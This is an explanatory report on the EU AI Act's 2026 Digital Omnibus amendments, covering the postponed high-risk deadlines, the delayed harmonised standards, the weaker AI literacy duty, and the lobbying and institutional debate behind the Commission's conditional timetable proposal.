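# The 2026 changes to the EU AI Act: later deadlines for high-risk AI and a weaker AI literacy duty

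## What did the AI Act originally require, and by when?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is a general law on artificial intelligence that binds companies and public bodies in every EU member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to begin later, in stages ending in August 2027. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act for the first time, through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law postponed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, and weakened organisations' duty to see that their staff understand AI.

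Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than personal purposes. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, which excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A provider that sells a system in the EU has the same duties wherever it is based.

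Two examples illustrate the rules. In the first, a software company sells a retail chain a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants for jobs in its shops. The software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. In the second, a manufacturer sells hospitals a medical device whose software checks scans for signs of disease. The manufacturer is the provider and each hospital is a deployer.

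### The risk tiers

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by the risk their use creates. The top tier consists of practices that Article 5 bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the eight in the 2024 text, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use only under detailed conditions. Nearly all of the dispute over the 2026 amendments concerns this tier. The third tier carries transparency duties. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and deployers must label deep fakes.

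All other AI systems are "minimal to no risk". The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an estimate from the time of the original proposal that 85% of AI systems would fall into this group. The Act sets no rules specific to this group, but from 2 February 2025 Article 4 required all providers and deployers, whatever the tier, to see to the AI literacy of their staff. The Commission's description of these systems as free of any requirements is therefore slightly inaccurate.

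The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. This chapter was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Parliament and the Council added it during the negotiations, according to *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025), written for the Parliament's research service.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Annex I lists the relevant laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The diagnostic software qualifies because EU medical device law requires an outside assessment for most software of this kind.

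The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the duties apply only once the EU writes matching requirements into the separate laws for those sectors.

Article 6(2) classifies AI systems as high-risk based on their use, regardless of the type of product. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The list includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so the CV-screening tool is high-risk under Article 6(2).

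Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for an assessment that a person then makes. A tool that only spotted duplicate applications could qualify for this exemption, but the CV-screening tool could not, because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database.

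### What providers had to do

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for a high-risk system, and Article 17 adds one for its provider. Under these articles, the provider must do the following.

- Manage risk (Article 9). The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduces them until it can judge what remains acceptable. It tests the system before sale against measures fixed in advance, and repeats the exercise throughout the system's life.
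- Control the data (Article 10). Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and correct them. For the CV tool, that means asking whether past hiring records taught it to prefer men.
- Document the system (Article 11). A technical file, complete before sale and kept current, must let an authority check compliance.
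- Build in logging (Article 12). The system must record events automatically, so that someone can later trace how it behaved.
- Inform the deployer (Article 13). The instructions must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances in which it may create risks.
- Make human oversight possible (Article 14). The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the habit of trusting its output, and override or stop it.
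- Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). The provider declares the accuracy figures in the instructions and protects the system against attacks such as tampering with its training data.
- Run a quality management system (Article 17). This is a set of written procedures for the company: how it tests, how it handles data, how it reports serious incidents, and which managers answer for what. A small firm may keep it proportionate to its size.

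The omnibus left most of this wording unchanged, so the list still describes what providers will have to do under the later deadlines. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes in marked-up text.

The provider must also sign a declaration that the system conforms to the Act and add the CE marking, the same mark that appears on toys and electrical goods. It must keep the technical file for ten years and any logs under its control for at least six months. A provider that has reason to think a system on the market breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

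Much of this is familiar to the medical device maker, because device law already requires risk management and technical files. Article 8(2) lets such companies add the AI paperwork to the documents they already keep. The CV-screening company has no similar documents to build on.

### What deployers had to do

Deployers have fewer duties, mostly set out in Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If they control the input data, they must make sure it suits the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system's performance and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities.

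The retailer would have needed at least a trained recruiter with the power to overrule the ranking. It would also have had to tell applicants about the tool, because deployers of Annex III systems must inform people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. If the retailer used the tool on its own employees, for example for promotions, it would have had to inform them and their representatives beforehand.

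Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. It then sends the result to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary retailer. A public hospital would not have to assess the diagnostic software either, because Article 27 applies only to systems that are high-risk under Annex III.

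A deployer can also unintentionally become a provider. Under Article 25, this happens when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. For example, a retailer that set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, instead of buying a CV tool, would take on all the duties of a provider.

### Conformity assessment and standards

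Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. Under Article 43, the provider does this assessment itself in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment. The CV-screening company would therefore have certified its own product, though an authority could later demand the file and the logs. For products under Annex I, Section A, the AI requirements become part of the assessment that product law already sets out. The diagnostic software would go before a notified body, an outside organisation officially designated to do such assessments.

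The articles are general, which makes the check difficult whoever does it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure or method of measurement. Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative" without specifying how a company would establish that. EU product law normally fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. In May 2023, the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act.

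Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. This means authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. If a provider does not apply them in full, or they do not cover every requirement, Article 17 requires its quality management system to set out how else it will comply. A provider that does without the standards has to work out for itself what the Act's general wording means, and it bears the risk that an authority will disagree. Biometrics is the only Annex III area where Article 43 involves notified bodies. There, a provider may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, in full.

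So the high-risk duties could legally apply without any standards, but the Act's designers had counted on having them. Marcelin and Killmayer report that the Commission's Joint Research Centre considered it crucial for the standards to appear before the high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the standards did not appear in time.

### The original timetable

Article 113 set a general application date of 2 August 2026, with exceptions. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, that date applied to Annex III systems, while Annex I systems had another year, until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same four-step schedule.

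| Date of application | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the AI literacy duty (Article 4) and the prohibited practices (Article 5) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; rules on notified bodies, governance and penalties, except fines for those model providers; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for Annex III systems; transparency rules (Article 50); measures to support innovation; start of enforcement |
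| 2 August 2027 | Article 6(1) and the duties for Annex I systems |

From 2 August 2026, the CV-screening company would have needed to have the risk management, data checks, technical file, self-assessment, CE marking and EU database entry in place for any new product. The retailer's duties would have begun on the same day. Under Article 111(2), a tool already on the market before that date stayed outside the high-risk rules until its design changed significantly, so a retailer using an older version might have seen no change.

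The diagnostic software would have faced no new high-risk duties on 2 August 2026, and its maker would have remained subject to medical device law. From 2 August 2027, newly marketed software of this kind would also have had to meet Articles 9 to 15, and the notified body would have checked those requirements alongside the medical ones. Hospitals would have had to oversee the software, monitor it and keep its logs.

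### How the EU changes a law

Changing any of these dates required a new law. The Commission can change some parts of the AI Act by itself, such as the list of uses in Annex III, but not the timetable. To change the other parts, it has to propose a law, which the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, can each amend. Negotiators from all three institutions then try to agree on a common text in meetings called trilogues. Parliament and the Council vote on that text, and it takes effect after publication in the Official Journal.

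EU lawmaking can be slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council reached its first position in December 2022, an informal deal followed in December 2023, and the Act was published on 12 July 2024.

An omnibus is an act that amends several laws, usually to simplify them. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and the regulations on civil aviation and machinery. Like any other proposed law, it had no legal force during negotiations, so companies had to treat 2 August 2026 as the binding date until the omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date.

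## Why was the EU not ready to apply the high-risk rules in August 2026?

By 2 August 2026, the Commission had not cited any harmonised standards for the AI Act, and other help that companies had been expecting was also late. The European Parliament and the Council gave these delays as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The official text of the omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), includes their explanation in its recitals, the numbered statements of reasons at the start of an EU law. In recital 2, they wrote that late standards and late national arrangements had caused "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". In recital 40, they pointed to "the delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and to the slow naming of national authorities, and warned of "a significant increase in implementation costs".

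Both recitals are about burden and cost, and neither contains a claim that companies could not have complied. Most companies could have. The most likely exception was a small group of biometric systems.

### Two missed deadlines

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The two bodies gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee on AI they had set up in June 2021. They had until 30 April 2025 to finish the standards, according to Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a law firm's briefing. That was fifteen months before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The final text of the Act appeared only in July 2024, which left about nine months to match their drafts to it. By September 2024 CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays", according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing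 Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025).

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the officials had found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. CEN and CENELEC then missed the April deadline. On 23 June 2025 the Commission issued a new request, based on the final Act, with a deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks later. The two organisations missed that deadline too.

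The committee's own plans were much slower. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides that JTC 21 prepared for national officials in September 2025, puts the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The same timeline has the high-risk duties starting in August 2026, so two months before the Commission proposed any delay, the committee already expected its first standards to arrive around the time companies would need them, or later. (The slides give the new deadline as August 2026, but the Commission's decision sets August 2025.)

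In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up work on the standards (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. A draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote, with any comments left for the next edition. The boards wanted the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

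The first standard to be finished was EN 18286, on quality management. The national standards bodies had approved it in a final vote by 10 July 2026, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal. That was ten weeks after the original start date for the high-risk duties and nearly three and a half years after the first request.

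### How JTC 21 works

Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, runs the committee's secretariat. National bodies like it appoint the experts, who work in groups on subjects such as risk management, data and cybersecurity. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the full committee's meeting in November 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) edits for the committee.

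A standard normally goes through the following steps.

1. A working group writes a draft, and committee members comment on it.
2. Commission officials check whether the draft could qualify as a harmonised standard.
3. National standards bodies open the draft to public comment, a stage called the public enquiry.
4. The working group settles the comments, and the national bodies vote on the final text.
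5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission reviews it again. If it accurately reflects the Act, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

Only the last step creates the presumption of conformity, so EN 18286, which was on sale in July 2026, had no legal effect until October.

The Commission has observers in the committee; there were seven when it replied to the Ombudsman. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they do not draft and have no say over technical content that meets the legal requirements.

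The Ombudsman had opened her inquiry after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that argues that large technology companies dominate the committee. The Commission replied that, in a survey of participants, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey is weak evidence because the Commission holds no official figures, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, not the expert's employer or clients. The reply evidently did not satisfy the Ombudsman, because on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

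### Why the standards ran late

JTC 21 gave national officials three reasons for the delay in its September 2025 slides: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of its experts were new to drafting standards. Commission officials told the committee's November meeting that the main problem was a shortage of technical expertise. These explanations are compatible, because a committee can have hundreds of members but few who understand both machine learning and how to write a standard.

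Outside accounts emphasize disagreement more. In 2024 the Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that participants often struggled to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith describes heated disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance. Smith, who built a public tracker of the standards, also calls the committee the largest that anyone in the field has seen. Its size adds to the work because the experts have to deal with every comment. In December 2025 the group writing the risk management standard was still finishing its review of more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft.

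The standards were also hard to write. The Commission asked for them to cover risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and to include "objectively verifiable criteria" and test methods where applicable. Engineers have much less experience of testing whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly than of testing whether a lift door closes safely, and people who agree that hiring should be fair can disagree about how to measure fairness.

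The committee also could not simply adopt existing international standards. The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on managing AI within an organisation, but the Commission judged it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its purpose differ from the Act's. The Act addresses harm to people, whereas ISO management standards treat risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. By September 2024 JTC 21 had also declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

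Some drafts suffered setbacks. In late 2025 the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft and listed the improvements it needed to qualify, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

### Where each standard stands

The Commission's request lists ten subjects, which the table below groups by article of the Act. The table combines the July 2026 status report from Danish Standards with the list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authority. It also includes the October citation of EN 18286. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

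| Subject | Standard | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| Data quality (Article 10) | prEN 18284 | With the Commission in July 2026; enquiry expected in September |
| Bias (Article 10) | prEN 18283 | With the Commission in July 2026; enquiry expected in September |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Public enquiry until 20 August 2026 |
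| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | Enquiry finished; comments under review before a new vote |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
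| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | prEN 18285 | In development |

Accuracy and robustness look like the largest gap in the standards. In December 2025 JTC 21 still planned a general standard covering both, with a public enquiry due to open in February 2026. By July the series meant to contain that standard had three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Luxembourg's list of major drafts included no general standard on accuracy either, though it did include unfinished international work on evaluating language-processing systems.

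On 21 October 2026 Marcelin and Killmayer still listed every standard except EN 18286 as in development. A week later a CEN-CENELEC newsletter described the work as being in its "final stretch", but EN 18286, the first standard, was cited almost nine months after its public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. At that speed the risk management and cybersecurity standards would gain legal effect around the end of April 2027. If the enquiries on bias and data quality opened in September 2026 and lasted about three months, those two standards would follow in about September 2027, some three months before the new date for Annex III systems. Skipping the final vote could save time, but that time would be lost if the standards had to be rewritten again.

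### The guidelines on what counts as high-risk

Standards help a provider that already knows its system is high-risk. To help companies decide whether a system is high-risk, Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

Less than two months before the February 2026 deadline, the Commission was still collecting material for the guidelines. It planned three online workshops for 10 to 12 December 2025. The first was on AI in regulated products, the second on uses such as employment, education and essential services, and the third on biometrics, policing, migration and justice. The Commission then missed the deadline. *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, by the law firm Kennedys, says only that the Commission "was expected to publish" the guidelines by then. In July 2026, Parliament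 and the Council still listed "alternative guidance" among the support measures that were late, though that phrase covers more than the Article 6(5) guidelines.

The CV-screening company did not need the guidelines, because its product is clearly high-risk. Their absence mattered more to companies whose products were harder to classify. For example, the maker of the tool that only spots duplicate applications would have had to decide alone whether its product was exempt, knowing that an authority might later disagree.

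### Why the Commission did not write its own specifications

If the standards bodies miss their deadline, the Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41, provided it has cited no suitable standard and expects to cite none within a reasonable period. These are technical rules that the Commission writes itself, and they give the same presumption of conformity as the standards would.

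After August 2025 the deadline had clearly been missed, but the other condition was open to argument because JTC 21 was still promising standards for late 2026. The Commission did not rely on that point when the Ombudsman asked about common specifications, in an inquiry that called for a reply by 15 January 2026. It answered that it was not planning any common specifications "at this stage". It said it preferred standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society, and that it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider only if the finished standards proved inadequate.

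Recital 40 is a little misleading when it lists common specifications among the things that were delayed. The standards were late despite years of work, whereas the Commission had chosen not to start on specifications. The choice is understandable. If the main problem was a shortage of experts, a second drafting project would probably have competed for the same people. But with the standards late, it left providers with neither route to a presumption of conformity in August 2026.

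### Too few notified bodies

Notified bodies must assess some high-risk systems, and they generally have to be designated under the AI Act first. Parliament and the Council named the late "conformity assessment frameworks at national level" as one of the problems. The list of codes that authorities use to define which types of AI each body may assess came only with the omnibus, days before the original deadline.

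The shortage of notified bodies affected fewer companies than the missing standards did. Of the systems due to be covered in August 2026, only biometric ones could need a notified body. The maker of the diagnostic software already had until August 2027 to comply.

The omnibus makes it easier to designate bodies that assess regulated products like this software. For example, a body that already assesses medical devices can use a single application and a unified procedure for both laws where the device rules provide for one. Even before it is designated under the AI Act, it can assess the AI in those devices for 18 months from 27 July 2026 if authorities have already checked its independence and competence. It must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. Since the duties for these products now begin in August 2028, the arrangement mainly helps manufacturers that want an early assessment.

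The law could have blocked sales of new biometric systems. With no harmonised standards or common specifications to apply, a company launching a system to recognise faces in a crowd could not assess it alone and needed a notified body. If no member state had designated one for biometric systems, the company could not lawfully have put the product on the market. For systems meant for police or migration authorities, Article 43 gives the notified body's role to the market surveillance authority, but this helped only where a country had named one. Systems already on sale could continue under the existing-systems exemption.

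### What the CV-screening company could have done

The CV-screening company did not face this barrier because its self-assessment does not depend on harmonised standards. It could therefore have met all the Act's requirements by August 2026 and sold the tool lawfully.

A provider could have taken its methods from international documents that were already on sale. Luxembourg's list includes ISO/IEC TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias in systems that classify or score, and the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality. The provider could also have used guides and legal opinions, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* points out. None of these would have given it a presumption of conformity.

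Suppose a company found that its hiring tool recommended women for interview less often than equally qualified men. Article 10 would have required it to look for such a pattern and take appropriate measures, but did not specify how to measure the gap, how many test cases to use or how small a remaining difference had to be. The company would have had to choose a method and a threshold and defend both in its technical file. An authority could have rejected either choice, and authorities in two countries could have reached different conclusions.

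The company could not have worked from drafts either, because those on bias and data quality, which matter most for a hiring tool, had not reached public enquiry by July 2026. The quality management draft had been open for comment since late 2025, but it deals with how a company organises its work. Even after that standard, EN 18286, was cited in October, the company could not use it to judge whether its rankings were accurate or fair enough.

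Before the standards appeared, a company would have paid engineers and lawyers to design its own approach to compliance. It might have paid again to adapt that approach to the standards once they were available. If it kept its own approach instead, it would still have lacked the legal presumption that its system complied with the Act.

The retailer using the tool depended much less on the standards. It could have met its own duties, such as training a recruiter to oversee the rankings, without them. But it needed clear instructions from the provider, including accuracy figures, and their quality would have depended on how well the provider had managed without the standards.

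## Who asked for a delay, and what did the Commission propose?

By June 2025, soon after the standards bodies had missed their first deadline, several governments and business groups were asking for a postponement. The Commission publicly ruled one out in July, but on 19 November 2025 it proposed a delay of up to 16 months for Annex III systems and up to 12 months for Annex I systems.

### Governments ask for a pause

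Pressure to soften the AI Act began before anyone was discussing its deadlines. US Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's "excessive" regulation in February 2025, according to The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. A month later, Meyer (2025) reported in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that some lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the EU would weaken it to satisfy American companies and the Trump administration.

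The idea of moving the dates became public in May, when the news service MLex reported that the Commission was considering a "stop-the-clock" law, according to PYMNTS. Such a law postpones duties that legislators have already agreed on. The EU had recently passed one for its rules on companies' sustainability reporting.

Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, suggested a delay to the other governments. *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes a Polish note that proposed later dates for the AI Act and other digital laws wherever technical standards were not yet available. Ministers discussed it in Luxembourg on 6 June. Czechia wanted a two-year delay for some parts that did not yet apply. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said his country was open to longer deadlines because the standards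 were late, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*. Spain warned that simplification must not turn into deregulation.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of digital policy, told the ministers that "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act" if the standards and guidelines were not ready in time. IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* quotes her remarks.

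Later that month Ulf Kristersson of Sweden became the first head of government to call for a pause. His office confirmed on 25 June that he would raise it with other EU leaders that week, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He had told the Swedish parliament that it was "confusing" for the Act to take effect without common standards. In July he wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asking for a grace period. MLex made the letter public in September in *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025).

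Poland, Germany and Sweden argued for a delay because standards were missing. Poland's proposal to delay only the rules that lacked standards was the closest to what the Commission eventually proposed.

### What business asked for

Business groups wanted more than extra time for the standards. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, said on the day of the Luxembourg meeting that it "strongly supports the delay". Writing for the Chamber, Helzer and Torres (2025) also objected that the Act's language was too broad and its obligations unclear, objections that would have applied equally if every standard had been ready.

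CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, also called for a pause in June. Its senior vice-president, Daniel Friedlaender, argued that critical parts of the Act were missing "just weeks before rules kick in", as InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act* reports. He was referring to the duties for general-purpose AI models, which were due on 2 August 2025; the high-risk rules were still more than a year away. The Commission had not yet published the voluntary code of practice meant to help companies meet the general-purpose duties.

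The best-known appeal was an open letter of 3 July 2025 from a group called the EU AI Champions. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* counts the heads of 46 companies, forums and associations among the signatories, though other outlets gave slightly different totals. They included the heads of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Philips, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral. The signatories asked the Commission for a "two-year ‘clock-stop’", to begin before the Act's main duties took effect, according to TechRepublic's *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years*. They wanted it to cover the general-purpose model duties due that August and the high-risk duties due in August 2026. They also asked the Commission to simplify the rules further.

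The signatories had different things at stake. Mistral builds general-purpose models, so it faced new duties within a month. The high-risk duties do not apply directly to the aircraft Airbus makes, but like any large employer, Airbus could become a deployer if it used AI to screen job applicants. Together, the signatories said the EU's complex rules threatened both European AI developers and the ability of other industries to use AI on a competitive scale.

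The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 as planned, despite the letter, but the signatories eventually got much of what they wanted on the high-risk rules.

### The Commission's refusals

The day after the letter, a journalist asked the Commission when it would decide whether to stop the clock. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied, "There is no stop the clock." He also ruled out a grace period and a pause. He said the law set the deadlines and the Commission's job was to enforce it. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) presented this as a rejection of the calls from companies and governments.

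The full exchange, recorded and transcribed in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), was less clear-cut. A second journalist said Virkkunen had told Politico earlier that week that the standards would be ready in August, that the Commission would then decide whether to stop the clock, and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were finished. He added that the August date was wrong, since nobody expected the standards before the summer of 2026.

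Regnier did not withdraw any of Virkkunen's statements. He said the standards "will be ready when they will be ready", and he had no timetable for them. He also said the Commission would propose a simplification omnibus later in the year.

His legal argument was correct but did not rule out a delay. The Commission had to apply the existing deadlines, but it was also the institution that could propose new ones. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, likewise reported that Virkkunen had promised a decision by late August, so the Commission was still considering a delay on the day its spokesperson said there would be none.

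August passed without a decision. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* that none would come before September and that the wait had left companies in "regulatory limbo" and given opponents of the rules time to lobby. At the end of August, CEN and CENELEC missed their second deadline for the standards.

In mid-September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness had become a standard reference for the Commission's simplification plans, called for a pause to the high-risk rules. On 22 September Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told Parliament's civil liberties committee that there would be no "overall moratorium on the AI Act", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). This refusal was narrower than Regnier's because it did not rule out postponing the high-risk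 rules alone.

### What changed by autumn

The outlook for the standards had changed little since July, when at least one journalist at the briefing already knew they would not arrive before mid-2026. The second missed deadline made their delay harder to deny, and political support for a postponement had also grown.

Denmark, which had taken over from Poland as chair of the Council's meetings, supported a delay. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said on 10 October that companies lacked the right guidelines and standards. "If they can't comply, what's the point?" she asked, in an interview reported in Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. She overstated the problem, since most companies could have complied without the standards, but her support meant that Denmark would probably welcome a proposal as chair. On 23 October the leaders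 of all the member states called on the Commission to propose further "ambitious simplification packages", including one on digital rules.

The Commission had also run a call for evidence on digital simplification from 16 September to 14 October, which drew 513 responses. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposal, reports that the most frequent concern was the delay in standards, guidance and enforcement arrangements. In an earlier consultation, 77.5% of companies developing AI had named this as their main difficulty in implementing the Act.

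Consumer associations and other campaign groups, some standardisation bodies and some citizens opposed a delay. They argued that it would discourage companies from investing in compliance. In *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), the civil liberties group Liberties said the Commission should reject "out of hand" calls to stop the clock.

### The leak and the question of American pressure

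On 7 November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a draft of the proposal, in an article also published by The Irish Times as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025). According to the article, the draft would give companies that broke the rules on the highest-risk uses of AI a one-year "grace period". Providers of generative AI already on the market would also get a year to adapt, and authorities would not impose fines under the new transparency rules until August 2027.

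The published proposal differed from the draft on all three points. It postponed the high-risk duties themselves instead of suspending the consequences of breaking them. It gave providers of existing generative AI systems six months, until 2 February 2027, to mark their output as artificial. It also dropped the general delay to transparency fines. Officials had told the Financial Times that the draft could still change.

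The same article contains the most direct evidence of American influence. An unnamed senior EU official said that Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington about changes to its digital laws, including the AI Act. The article also describes EU officials as wary of provoking the White House when Europe feared a trade war and the loss of American intelligence and weapons for Ukraine. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but its article *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025) added that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had been urging changes for months.

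This is good evidence that the two sides discussed the Act, but it does not show that the US government asked for this particular delay, or that the Commission would have kept the original dates without American pressure. European governments had been publicly asking for a postponement since June, and they had their own reason, because the standards were missing. The Commission said only that it was considering various options and remained "fully behind the AI Act and its objectives".

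### How the conditional clock would have worked

The Commission adopted its proposal, published as COM(2025) 836, on 19 November. The main change was to Article 113, which sets the Act's timetable. The Commission proposed a four-step procedure that would make the start date of the high-risk rules depend on when companies had enough help to comply, rather than choosing a new date.

1. The Commission would assess whether "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These could include harmonised standards, common specifications and its own guidelines.
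2. If they were, it would adopt a decision confirming this.
3. The decision would start a countdown. The high-risk rules would apply six months later to Annex III systems and twelve months later to Annex I systems.
4. If the Commission took no decision, or took one too late, the rules would apply anyway on fixed latest dates. These were 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

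If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 March 2027, new CV-screening tools, which are Annex III systems, would have had to comply six months later, from 1 September 2027. That is three months before the latest possible date, 2 December 2027. If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 July 2027, the six months would have ended on 1 January 2028, so the 2 December date would have applied instead.

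The table adds the diagnostic software, an Annex I system, to the example.

| Date of the Commission's decision | Rules apply to the CV-screening tool | Rules apply to the diagnostic software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (latest date) | 1 July 2028 |
| 1 October 2027, or no decision | 2 December 2027 (latest date) | 2 August 2028 (latest date) |

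The last day on which a decision could have brought forward the date for Annex III systems was therefore 2 June 2027. Commission officials confirmed this in *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), slides they presented to national officials in December. For Annex I systems, the same calculation gives 2 August 2027.

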